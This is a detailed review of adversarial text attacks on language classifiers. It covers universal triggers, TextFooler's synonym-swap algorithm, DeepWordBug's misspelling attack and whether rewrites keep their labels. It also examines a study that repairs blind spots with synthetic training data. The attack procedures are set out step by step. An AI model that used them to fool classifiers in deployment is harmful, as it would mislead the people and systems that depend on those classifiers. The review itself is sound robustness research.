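Arockiaraj and colleagues used a simpler method. They kept Wallace's search but allowed only common grammatical patterns, such as an adverb, an adjective and a noun, and penalized phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to as low as 4% on positive reviews, and from 89.3% to 12.1% on negative reviews. When they ran Wallace's original search, accuracy fell to 8.6% and 9.3% respectively, so requiring natural phrasing seems to have barely weakened the attack.

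The comparison is weak evidence of how much naturalness weakens a trigger, though, because Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ban sentiment words. One of their triggers for positive reviews is "irredeemably disgusting garbage", and one for negative reviews is "wondrously radiant vitality". A person would also consider a review that began with the first phrase at least partly negative. The gradient search was hardly necessary either. When they sampled words at random and kept the most damaging, they got "pointless sooooo lifeless", which lowered accuracy to 11.3%. With the grammar and fluency filters added, random sampling lowered accuracy to 9.0%.

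Song and colleagues' triggers have a milder form of the same problem. A reader can ignore "zoning tapping fiennes" as noise, but a phrase that makes sense may add a claim of its own. Their trigger for neutral SNLI examples begins "the man drowned in hospital". When this is placed before a hypothesis about people at a beach, the premise may well contradict the added claim, and a model that answers "contradiction" might be right. The problem is worst in fact-checking, where triggers often reverse the claim they are added to, as Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) report in *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*.

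## Do the rewrites keep the meaning?

If a rewrite changes the correct answer, as triggers that reverse a claim do, then a change in the model's answer reveals no error or blind spot. In one case, a program changed a film review from saying that the makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to saying that they "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A BERT classifier switched from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack. But someone who calls a film baffling and sappy probably didn't enjoy it, so the classifier's new answer was reasonable.

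Ribeiro and colleagues had people reject the SEARs that changed the meaning. Many later attacks relied on similarity scores instead.

### How TextFooler works

The program in that example was TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, until the prediction changes. It reads the model's probabilities but doesn't need access to the model's parameters. TextFooler became the standard attack of this kind, and researchers still compare new attacks with it.

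It starts by finding the words that matter most to the model. It deletes each word $w_i$ from the text $X$ in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label $Y$ falls:

$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word is enough to change the prediction, the word's score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.60 without "riveting" and to 0.90 without "romantic", so the two words score 0.35 and 0.05. TextFooler will replace "riveting" first. It never replaces very common words such as "the".

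To replace a word, TextFooler looks up the 50 nearest words in an embedding space. It measures nearness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues set the minimum at 0.7. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" are often close together in ordinary embeddings because they occur in similar sentences, so TextFooler uses embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to push antonyms apart. It also drops any candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word.

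TextFooler then tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the sentences before and after the swap into vectors, and TextFooler rejects the candidate if their cosine similarity is too low. If any surviving candidates change the prediction, TextFooler stops searching and uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label the most and moves on to the next word.

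The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on short film reviews and from 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI. Jin and colleagues also had people check 100 review rewrites from an attack on an LSTM and 100 SNLI rewrites from an attack on BERT. The judges gave the original and the rewrite the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the similarity of the two versions at 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

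### Tighter constraints

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It distinguishes four constraints that an attack may have to meet and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | What it requires | A rewrite that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
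| Grammaticality | The rewrite adds no grammatical errors | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Overlap | Few characters change | A version full of misspellings such as "5umm3r's" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers don't suspect an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, which also swaps in synonyms. Crowdworkers rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The researchers consider 4 ("agree") the minimum for a valid rewrite.

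The wording of the question may explain much of the difference from the earlier check. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some were errors that people almost never make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". Crowdworkers who saw real film reviews mixed with TextFooler's rewrites correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

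Morris and colleagues then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They used human ratings to choose new similarity thresholds, 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected any rewrite that added a grammatical error. The table compares the two versions' attacks on BERT.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, strict | Attack success, original | Attack success, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
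| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Not rated | Not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI, a more varied inference dataset | Not rated | Not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in success. Without it, the strict version succeeded between 52.9% and 87.1% of the time, whereas removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points. Most of TextFooler's success seems to have come from replacing words with only loosely related ones.

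Lax constraints also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When Morris and colleagues gave both attacks the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose constraints and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

Some of the successes that disappeared may have been valid, because a threshold strict enough to raise the average rating to about 4 will also reject many good rewrites. The figures cover a model from 2018 and only one way of rephrasing, so we can't infer from them how often current models fail.

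Morris and colleagues also list ten randomly chosen attacks on film reviews, with BERT's confidence. The original TextFooler succeeded in nine of them. In six of these, BERT's confidence in its new answer was below 65%, the threshold that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, so these were unsure errors if they were errors at all. BERT was most confident in its new answer, at 99.8%, when "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". "Just" can mean "barely", but here it reads more like "simply", so BERT had some reason to change its answer. A better candidate for a confident error is the change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which took BERT from 99.1% negative to 86.6% positive.

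Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest a risk in keeping only the most confident flips, since a model may be confident because the rewrite changed the text's meaning.

### Preserved meaning and preserved labels

A defender of these attacks can reply that a classifier only has to get the label right, and a rewrite may shift a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Two examples from Jin and colleagues show why it is better to test whether the label stays the same than whether every nuance does.

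In the first, a negative review complains of characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changed these phrases to "impossibly engineered circumstances" and "fully estranged", and the classifier switched to positive. "Engineered" is milder than "contrived", so the meaning has shifted, but the positive label is wrong because the review is still a complaint.

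In the second example, the premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the hypothesis is "a kid is running". An attack replaces "kid" with "girl" in the hypothesis. The kid in the premise may not be a girl, so the premise no longer entails the hypothesis, and a model that switches to "neutral" is right.

| | Film review | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | Negative → Negative | Entailment → Neutral |
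| Model's answer | Negative → Positive | Entailment → Neutral |
| Does the attack count it as a success? | Yes | Yes |
| Has the model made an error? | Yes | No |

Whether a swap is valid therefore depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" changes the meaning of a film review but would rarely change its sentiment. The label can also change when the meaning doesn't. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern English from Shakespeare's. Replacing "why" with its old synonym "wherefore" would keep the meaning but change the correct label.

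Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge texts from nine word-swap attacks on sentiment classifiers. The participants gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original's. They also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks seem responsible for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

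Participants gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the correct label, not significantly below the 88.8% for unaltered texts. But they rated how well these texts preserved the original meaning at only 2.47 out of 4, between "somehow" and "almost". On sentiment, then, most of TextFooler's successes were probably real errors by the model, despite the low ratings that Morris and colleagues found. For two other attacks, BAE and CLARE, people labelled only 55.4% of the texts correctly, barely better than guessing.

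Rewrites change the correct label more easily in some other tasks. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy at judging whether two questions were duplicates fell to 71.5% when TextFooler altered the pairs. In one case, TextFooler changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

The problem persists in newer attacks. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, had ten volunteers label the output of five attacks on BERT, all more recent than TextFooler. On short film reviews, the volunteers chose the original label for only 62.8% to 70.4% of the rewrites. On long reviews, the figure was 86.9% to 90.6% for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth. Long reviews probably kept their label more often because they usually express the opinion several times, while in a 20-word review it can depend on one or two words.

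### Triggers that reverse a claim

Atanasova and colleagues attacked a fact-checking model, which classifies evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or being insufficient. They searched for one-word triggers that would change the model's output from "supports" to "refutes". The ten most effective triggers lowered the model's F1 score on supported claims from 0.938 to an average of 0.060.

The top three were "only", "nothing" and "nobody". Putting "nobody" in front of a supported claim arguably turns it into one that the evidence refutes, in which case the model's new answer is correct.

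Atanasova and colleagues then added a second objective to the search. A separate model scored how similar each claim was with and without the trigger, and the search had to keep this score high while still fooling the fact-checker. With the new triggers, F1 on the same claims fell only to an average of 0.702. Averaged over all six ways of turning one label into another, F1 was 0.866 without triggers, 0.602 with the original triggers and 0.763 with the new ones. Effective triggers were much harder to find when they also had to preserve the claim's meaning.

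The similarity score was poor at catching negation, though. "Never" was the strongest new trigger for turning "supports" into "refutes" and lowered F1 to 0.048. Claims with "never" in front still averaged 4.27 out of 5 for similarity.

The same doubt applies to "nobody" in SNLI, since Atanasova and colleagues argue that triggers for inference tasks often change the meaning too. But this doubt does not affect the evidence from unaltered examples that SNLI models rely on misleading clues.

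In a further experiment, Atanasova and colleagues avoided the problem by having people label the altered claims. GPT-2 wrote 156 new claims around the triggers from the second search, and annotators decided the correct label for each. The fact-checker's F1 on these claims was 0.635. Because people labeled the claims after they were written, a negation in a claim did not make its label wrong. One claim that fooled the model in these experiments stated that Kamala Harris did not defeat Sanchez, and its correct label was "refutes" because the evidence showed that Harris won. Some claims were hard even for people to label, and the two annotators disagreed often enough that a third had to settle the disputed cases.

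### Language models as judges

Recent attacks often use a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) supports this approach by arguing that cosine similarity and BERTScore, another automatic measure, can be misleading, especially about negation. In the *SECA* (2025) attack, GPT-4.1-Nano proposes rewrites and the stronger GPT-4.1-Mini answers yes or no to whether each is equivalent to the original.

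Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, set a stricter standard, requiring the original question and its rewrite to entail each other. They rewrote questions about a document and counted an attack as successful when the model's answer was no longer faithful to the document. On documents that contradict common knowledge, one attack succeeded on 70.3% of the questions that GPT-5-mini had originally answered faithfully.

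Two people checked 150 examples. Their agreement with the judge about equivalence was 0.68 and 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but some of the rewrites Sharma and colleagues print as examples are doubtful. One changed a question about the "initial suspected cause" of an earthquake to ask about "the leading theory for what triggered" it. The document names the fault that people suspected first, then reports that two institutes disagreed about the real cause. The model replied that it could not answer, which is wrong for the original question but defensible for the rewrite. Another rewrite changed "the total number of shares" to "the total number per share".

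A judge that is usually right can still let through many false successes, because rewrites that change the question are the most likely to change the answer. Suppose a judge accepts 100 rewrites, of which 90 keep the meaning and ten do not. The model makes an error on nine of the 90 and correctly changes its answer on eight of the other ten. Eight of the 17 reported successes are then false, although the judge was right about 90% of the rewrites it accepted.

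A judge may also approve rewrites only because they are almost identical to the originals. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for rewording text, therefore also measures how many characters changed. A high approval rate then counts as evidence only if the wording changed substantially. This check helps show that a paraphraser works, but it can't catch a case like "girl", where a small edit changes the answer.

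### What a valid test must check

A valid test has to establish the correct answer to the new text, $y(x')$, without assuming it matches the old one. The model has made an error only if $f(x') \neq y(x')$.

People who supply $y(x')$ should see the new text without the original or the model's answer, since either could sway them. They should also label some unaltered texts, because Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people don't always agree with a dataset's labels even on those. The check needs to cover the rewrites that changed the prediction, since a random sample of all rewrites would understate the problem. If people can't agree on the answer to a rewrite, the model's answer shouldn't count as an error.

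Even when a rewrite keeps the meaning, an ordinary user might not write it. TextFooler mostly preserved the label, but participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues thought a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts.

Rewrites that change the correct label are still useful once someone relabels them. The hypothesis about the girl, relabelled "neutral", becomes a test for overstability. A model that still answers "entailment" is wrong, and an attack that counts only changed predictions would miss this error.

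## Using attacks to find and repair blind spots: Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025)

Attack studies mostly count flipped predictions without measuring how confident the model was in its wrong answer. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2025) used attacks to produce confident errors, had people or a language model explain them, and turned the explanations into new training data.

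By their definition, a model makes a confident error on a rewritten text $x'$ if

$$f(x')\neq y(x'),\qquad c(x')\geq \kappa,\qquad y(x')=y(x)$$

Here $f(x')$ is the prediction, $c(x')$ is its confidence and $y$ is the correct label. The last condition requires the rewrite to leave the correct label unchanged, which rules out changes like "kid" to "girl". For an unaltered text, the prediction only has to be wrong and confident.

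Lippmann and colleagues set the confidence threshold κ at 0.65, following Lakkaraju and colleagues, who gave no reason for the value. Lakkaraju and colleagues used it only to decide which predictions to search, where a low threshold just adds candidates. Lippmann and colleagues also use it to measure whether a repair has worked, so the value matters much more. It is low for their tasks, which all have two labels, because confidence can't fall below 0.5 with two labels. At 0.65, the predicted label is less than twice as probable as the other.

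Some attacks produce errors far above this threshold. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give an example in *TextAttack*, which presents the software that Lippmann and colleagues used for their attacks. A BERT sentiment classifier labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When TextFooler changed "Perfect" to "Spotless", the classifier switched to negative with 100% confidence.

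### Misspellings as a source of errors

Lippmann and colleagues collected the model's confident errors on validation data, which it had not seen in training. To get more, they attacked the same data with TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, designed DeepWordBug as a black-box attack. Like TextFooler, it first works out which words matter most to the prediction. One of its scores compares the end of the text with and without the word $x_i$:

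$$\mathrm{Tail}(x_i)=F(x_i,x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)-F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$

$F$ is the model's score for its original prediction. In "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the tail score of "favorite" is $F$("favorite restaurant") − $F$("restaurant"). The head score makes the same comparison using the text up to the word, and another score is calculated by replacing the word with an "unknown" token.

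DeepWordBug then makes one edit to each of the top words. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Taem" for "Team"), substitute a letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). A limit on the total number of edits keeps the text readable.

Many models of the time had a fixed vocabulary and treated all words outside it as the same unknown token, so a single typo could hide a word completely. BERT and Llama 2 instead split a word that isn't in their vocabulary into pieces that are, but the pieces of a misspelled word may have little to do with its meaning.

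Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets, allowing up to 30 edits per text. The best scoring method lowered accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value for a model that reads words and about 48% for a model that reads single characters. When they chose the words or characters at random, accuracy fell by only 7% and 11%, respectively.

Real typos are probably more like the random ones, since people don't aim their mistakes at the words a classifier depends on. A user who happens to misspell one of those words will still cause the same error, so DeepWordBug finds a weakness that users can run into, but it greatly overstates how often they will.

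### From one error to new training examples

The next step, which Lippmann and colleagues call *abstraction*, is to work out what an error has in common with others. A person or GPT-3.5 Turbo reads the original text and the rewrite, then describes a pattern that might have misled the classifier. In *extrapolation*, the person or model also reads this hypothesis and proposes a different pattern that might cause errors too. Finally, the person or model writes and labels a new example to fit each hypothesis.

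Lippmann and colleagues illustrate the process with a classifier that labels "I'm honestly so sad" as negative. When "dejected" replaces "sad", the classifier labels the sentence as positive with 94% confidence.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Abstraction | The classifier has trouble with less common words, such as "dejected" for "sad" |
| New example | "Dejected doesn't even begin to describe my state of mind" |
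| Extrapolation | The classifier has trouble with the uncommon word "despairing" |
| New example | A sentence about despairing farmers whose crops wither in a drought |

This is a small extrapolation, since "despairing" is another uncommon word for unhappiness. A classifier that fails on both words may have a single blind spot.

*Illuminating Blind Spots* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), a preprint of the same study, includes an example from the experiments that shows how uncertain the explanations can be. A film review complains that the director uses stock footage in a "haphazard" manner, and TextFooler changed the word to "thoughtless". A participant explained that "Haphazard can be intentional, vs thoughtless is unplanned". GPT-3.5 suggested that the new adjective alters the sentiment and may change the reader's view of the director's skill. But "thoughtless" is at least as critical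 as "haphazard", so neither explanation accounts for the classifier's switch to positive. If the new word had made the review positive, the classifier's new label would have been correct.

The researchers did not test the hypotheses on the classifier. They could have added "thoughtless" to other negative reviews to see whether the predictions changed, much as Ribeiro and colleagues measured how many predictions each of their rules flipped. Automatic filters removed new texts that were under 40 characters or too unlike the reference texts, but did not test whether the classifier misclassified the new examples. Extrapolation may therefore have found new blind spots or only produced more varied training data.

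### The experiment

The classifiers were BERT, with 110 million parameters, and Llama 2, with 7 billion. Half of the new examples came from abstraction and half from extrapolation, and together they increased the size of each training set by 2%.

| Dataset | Question for the classifier | Training examples | New examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 3,668 | 73 | 1,725 |
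| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 25,000 | 500 | 12,500 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 104,743 | 2,095 | 5,463 |

The human data came from 168 people recruited online. Lippmann and colleagues gave each person two worked examples but gave GPT-3.5 none, because examples made its writing too uniform. For comparison, they also retrained the classifiers on confident errors they had already found, with the labels corrected. This relabelling method added the same number of examples but no new text.

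They then attacked the test data again, this time aiming at the retrained classifiers, and counted the confident errors.

| Classifier and dataset | Attack | Original | Relabelled errors | GPT-3.5 data | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | TextFooler | 952 | 911 | 851 | 418 |
| BERT, MRPC | DeepWordBug | 936 | 898 | 882 | 802 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1,882 | 1,732 | 1,241 | 1,518 |
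| BERT, IMDB | DeepWordBug | 1,682 | 1,621 | 1,448 | 1,412 |
| BERT, QNLI | TextFooler | 1,923 | 1,796 | 1,536 | 2,028 |
| BERT, QNLI | DeepWordBug | 2,597 | 1,907 | 1,746 | 2,325 |
| Llama 2, MRPC | TextFooler | 301 | 277 | 149 | 144 |
| Llama 2, MRPC | DeepWordBug | 293 | 268 | 164 | 140 |
| Llama 2, IMDB | TextFooler | 892 | 781 | 604 | 658 |
| Llama 2, IMDB | DeepWordBug | 810 | 742 | 689 | 702 |
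| Llama 2, QNLI | TextFooler | 879 | 856 | 741 | 857 |
| Llama 2, QNLI | DeepWordBug | 952 | 929 | 890 | 924 |

In their introduction, Lippmann and colleagues put the average reduction at 22.37% with GPT-3.5's data and 15.78% with human data. The twelve reductions in the table instead average 23.43% for GPT-3.5's data and 21.68% for human data, as the results section reports. Adding up all the errors before comparing gives 22.4% and 15.4%, which is close to the introduction. Human data looks nearly as good as GPT-3.5's if each row counts equally, but clearly worse if each error does, because almost half of the errors are from QNLI, where human data helped least.

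Relabelling reduced confident errors by an average of 8.86% for BERT and 7.06% for Llama 2. GPT-3.5's data did better than relabelling in all twelve rows, and human data did better in nine. This is decent evidence that writing new examples works better than reusing old errors. It doesn't show that the hypotheses made the new examples useful, because Lippmann and colleagues didn't compare them with new examples written without a hypothesis.

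The only increase, from 1,923 to 2,028, came from human data on QNLI, a task several participants had not understood. On MRPC with BERT, people did much better than GPT-3.5. Their 73 examples more than halved the confident errors under TextFooler, but the same number of human examples reduced them by only 14% under DeepWordBug. Since the table gives a single figure for each setting, we can't tell how much of this difference is chance variation between training runs.

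The human data cost $1,072 and GPT-3.5's data cost $46. In the preprint, Lippmann and colleagues add that a small minority of the participants' answers looked like ChatGPT's. If some participants did use ChatGPT, some of the human data came from a language model, which makes the comparison between the two less reliable.

Other researchers have since applied learning from failures to larger models. Li et al. (2025), in *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, generated queries on which models with 3 to 8 billion parameters failed, then used them to build training data for safety, honesty and mathematics. Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, had frontier models analyse the mistakes of a weaker model that handles text and images. The frontier models wrote over 553,000 corrective examples, and training on them could work better than training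 on the same amount of extra real data.

### Which errors did the repair remove?

Lippmann and colleagues set out to repair both the blind spots that models acquire in normal training and those that attacks expose. Their results don't separate the two, because they reported the classifiers' accuracy on the original test data but reported the number of confident errors only after the attack.

BERT's accuracy on MRPC was 82.38%, so it got about 304 of the 1,725 unaltered test examples wrong. After TextFooler's attack, it made 952 confident errors. Even if all 304 natural errors were confident and the 952 includes them, the attack must have caused at least 648 of them.

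| Classifier and dataset | Errors before the attack | Confident errors after TextFooler | Confident errors caused by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 304 | 952 | At least 648 |
| BERT, IMDB | 645 | 1,882 | At least 1,237 |
| BERT, QNLI | 553 | 1,923 | At least 1,370 |
| Llama 2, MRPC | 158 | 301 | At least 143 |
| Llama 2, IMDB | 600 | 892 | At least 292 |
| Llama 2, QNLI | 542 | 879 | At least 337 |

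For BERT, the attack caused at least 65% of the confident errors on every dataset. The true share may be much higher, because attack programs normally skip texts that the model already gets wrong. If Lippmann and colleagues left these texts out of their count, the attack caused all of the confident errors.

After retraining with GPT-3.5's data, Llama 2 made 604 confident errors on IMDB under TextFooler. Its accuracy of 94.96% implies about 630 natural errors, so anywhere from none to all of the 604 could be natural errors.

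The accuracy figures provide no evidence that the repair fixed natural errors. Lippmann and colleagues point out that accuracy stayed within about one point of the original, but it fell in 22 of the 24 settings with new data, so the classifiers usually made slightly more errors on unaltered text. They may have made those errors with less confidence, which would still be an improvement, but checking this would require a separate count of confident errors.

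### Fewer errors or less confidence?

The repair seems to have changed the classifiers' confidence more than their answers on the attacked text as well. Lippmann and colleagues report accuracy under attack in an appendix, so we can calculate BERT's total number of errors on MRPC under TextFooler.

| | Original BERT | After retraining on human data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 9.80% | 12.99% |
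| All errors | 1,556 | 1,501 |
| Confident errors | 952 | 418 |
| Unsure errors | 604 | 1,083 |

This was the largest reduction in the main experiment. Confident errors fell by 534, but total errors fell by only 55, so most of the improvement came from errors whose confidence dropped below the threshold. The attack's reported success rate fell only from 71.83% to 68.29%, which supports the same conclusion, although it is hard to reconcile with these accuracies.

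A drop in confidence only helps if the classifier stays confident when it is right. Otherwise, a system that sends unsure cases to a person will send many correct answers as well.

Lippmann and colleagues conclude that their method improves calibration, because the retrained classifiers were less confident in their wrong answers, especially at the highest levels of confidence. That pattern also means the low threshold alone did not produce the result. However, their evidence covers only wrong answers, and calibration also depends on how confident the classifiers are when they are right.

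Temperature scaling, the method that divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, shows why this matters. With two labels, confidence depends only on the difference $d$ between their scores:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

At $T=1$, a difference of 2.2 gives a confidence of 0.90. At $T=4$, the same difference gives 0.63, which is below the threshold. Raising $T$ from 1 to 4 would therefore move every confident error with confidence below about 0.92 under the threshold, without changing any answers. It would lower the confidence of correct answers in the same way. A comparison with temperature scaling would have shown how much the new examples add beyond this simple adjustment.

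Training directly on attacked text can change the answers more, but it has a downside. Morris and colleagues did this with an LSTM, an older type of network, on short film reviews. They regenerated the attacks during training so that the examples targeted the model's current weaknesses.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Under DeepWordBug | Under TextFooler | Under another misspelling attack |
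|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.30% | 23.46% | 2.23% | 59.01% |
| Against DeepWordBug | 73.16% | 44.74% | 13.42% | 58.28% |
| Against TextFooler | 61.85% | 40.09% | 29.63% | 52.60% |

Training against DeepWordBug helped less against TextFooler than against DeepWordBug, and did not help at all against the other misspelling attack. Lippmann and colleagues apparently tested each retrained classifier only with the attack that supplied the errors for its retraining, so their results don't show whether training on synonym-based examples also protects a classifier from typos, or the reverse.

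### Did the rewrites keep their labels?

The count of confident errors also depends on whether the attacks preserved the correct labels. Lippmann and colleagues inspected 100 random rewrites and found none that changed the correct label. If they judged these correctly, the true rate of label changes is probably below about 3%, since a higher rate would usually produce at least one in a sample of 100.

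That result is surprisingly good, since people in other studies often disagreed with the original labels of attacked texts, including when detecting duplicate questions, a task very similar to MRPC. Lippmann and colleagues don't say who did the inspection or whether the inspectors could see the original texts. A random sample of rewrites can also understate the problem.

One of their examples raises the same doubt. An attack changed the date "June 15" to "John 15", and a participant noticed that the new version looks like a Bible reference. Lippmann and colleagues present this as an insight that GPT-3.5 missed. But if the text now refers to the Bible, the attack has changed its meaning.

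Whether the label has changed depends on the dataset, which they don't name. A film review would probably keep its sentiment. In MRPC, a sentence about something that happened on June 15 may no longer match one that mentions "John 15". In QNLI, "John 15" would not answer a question about a date. A reader might also take "John" for a typo and work out the intended date, so the old label could still be correct. This one doubtful case suggests that the inspectors may have been lenient or that the sample missed such cases, but it doesn't disprove the finding of zero in 100.

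### Planted blind spots

Lippmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence of repairing natural blind spots, because nobody knows where those blind spots are. They therefore ran a preliminary test on blind spots they had created themselves. They removed IMDB training reviews that contained any of 600 positive words, 600 negative words or a mixture of both, and trained an LSTM on the remaining reviews. For comparison, they trained one LSTM on all the reviews and another on a random selection.

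They then wrote hypotheses that exactly described the missing reviews, had GPT-3.5 write matching examples, and retrained the models. The table shows accuracy on unaltered reviews and the number of confident errors under TextFooler.

| Reviews removed from training | Reviews left | Accuracy before and after repair | Confident errors before and after repair | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25,000 | 88.03% → 88.03% | 1,725 → 784 | 55% |
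| Random reviews | 2,500 | 78.55% → 78.61% | 3,785 → 2,593 | 31% |
| Those with the positive words | 2,439 | 75.10% → 74.25% | 4,607 → 1,201 | 74% |
| Those with the negative words | 3,138 | 76.64% → 77.38% | 4,394 → 845 | 81% |
| Those with the mixed words | 2,438 | 74.17% → 74.81% | 9,231 → 2,331 | 75% |

Confident errors fell much further in the models with planted blind spots than in the model trained on a similar number of random reviews. This suggests that examples aimed at a known blind spot reduce confident errors more than extra text in general does. But some of the reduction must have another cause, because confident errors also fell by 55% in the model trained on all the reviews, which had no planted blind spot.

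The test also leaves out the hardest part of the method, which is inferring from errors what is missing, as the participants tried to do with "thoughtless". Unlike a developer, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it.

The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with a successful repair. Before the repair, the three models with planted blind spots were about 2 to 4 points less accurate than the model trained on random reviews, so the missing words seem to have caused some errors on ordinary reviews too. If the new examples had filled the gaps, most of this difference should have disappeared, but it shrank by less than a point in two models and grew in the third. For the mixed words, confident errors under attack fell by 6,900, but errors on the 12,500 unaltered reviews fell by only about 80.

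The attack also remained almost as effective as before. After the repair, the model that had lost the negative words classified 77.38% of unaltered reviews correctly, and TextFooler flipped its prediction on 77.35% of all reviews. The attack apparently still succeeded on nearly every review the model had got right. As with BERT on MRPC, the repair mostly made the wrong answers less confident.

Lippmann and colleagues knew which words they had removed, so they could have counted the confident errors on unaltered reviews containing those words, before and after the repair. This would have directly tested whether a repair based on attacks helps reviewers who just happen to use one of the missing words.

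## Ordinary rewording in large language models

TextFooler and DeepWordBug edit a text until the model fails, so their success rates don't show how often a model fails when someone happens to phrase a question differently. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They reworded benchmark questions without selecting the rewordings that caused errors, then gave every version to 13 language models, from small open models to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

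Two of their four benchmarks test factual knowledge. SimpleQA has short, hard questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The other two test mathematics, with school-level word problems in GSM8K and harder problems in MATH-500.

### Making and checking the rewordings

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings. Each request included a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses, or about tone, such as "casual" or "polite". Three filters then removed unsuitable candidates.

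The first filter divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter question and kept only rewordings that scored below 0.8. "What's been the result of this publicity?" shares six of its seven words with "What has been the result of this publicity?", so it scores 0.86. The filter would reject the kind of contraction that misled BiDAF, so the study leaves out the tiny edits used in many SEAs.

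The second filter used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether the two versions made the same request. The third used a natural language inference model and required each version to entail the other with a score of at least 0.75. A one-way test could miss a rewording that drops a detail, since the original may still entail the vaguer question.

Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs. They agreed with the filters on between 92.4% of pairs (GSM8K) and 98.0% (TruthfulQA).

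The models used deterministic decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. In principle, the same prompt then always produces the same answer, so any difference between two answers comes from the wording of the prompts.

### How a steady score can hide changing answers

Suppose a model answers five questions, each in its original wording and four others.

| | Original | A | B | C | D |
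|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Question 2 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Question 3 | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Question 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Question 5 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |

The model scores 60% in every column, but Faghih and colleagues' other measures show how much changes with the wording. A developer who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that wording makes no difference.

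| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Right answers across all wordings | 60% |
| Mismatch rate | Questions where the original's outcome differs from the most common outcome among the rewordings | 40% (questions 2 and 3) |
| Conflicting outcomes | Questions with at least two different outcomes | 60% (questions 2, 3 and 5) |
| At least one | Questions answered correctly in some wording | 80% |
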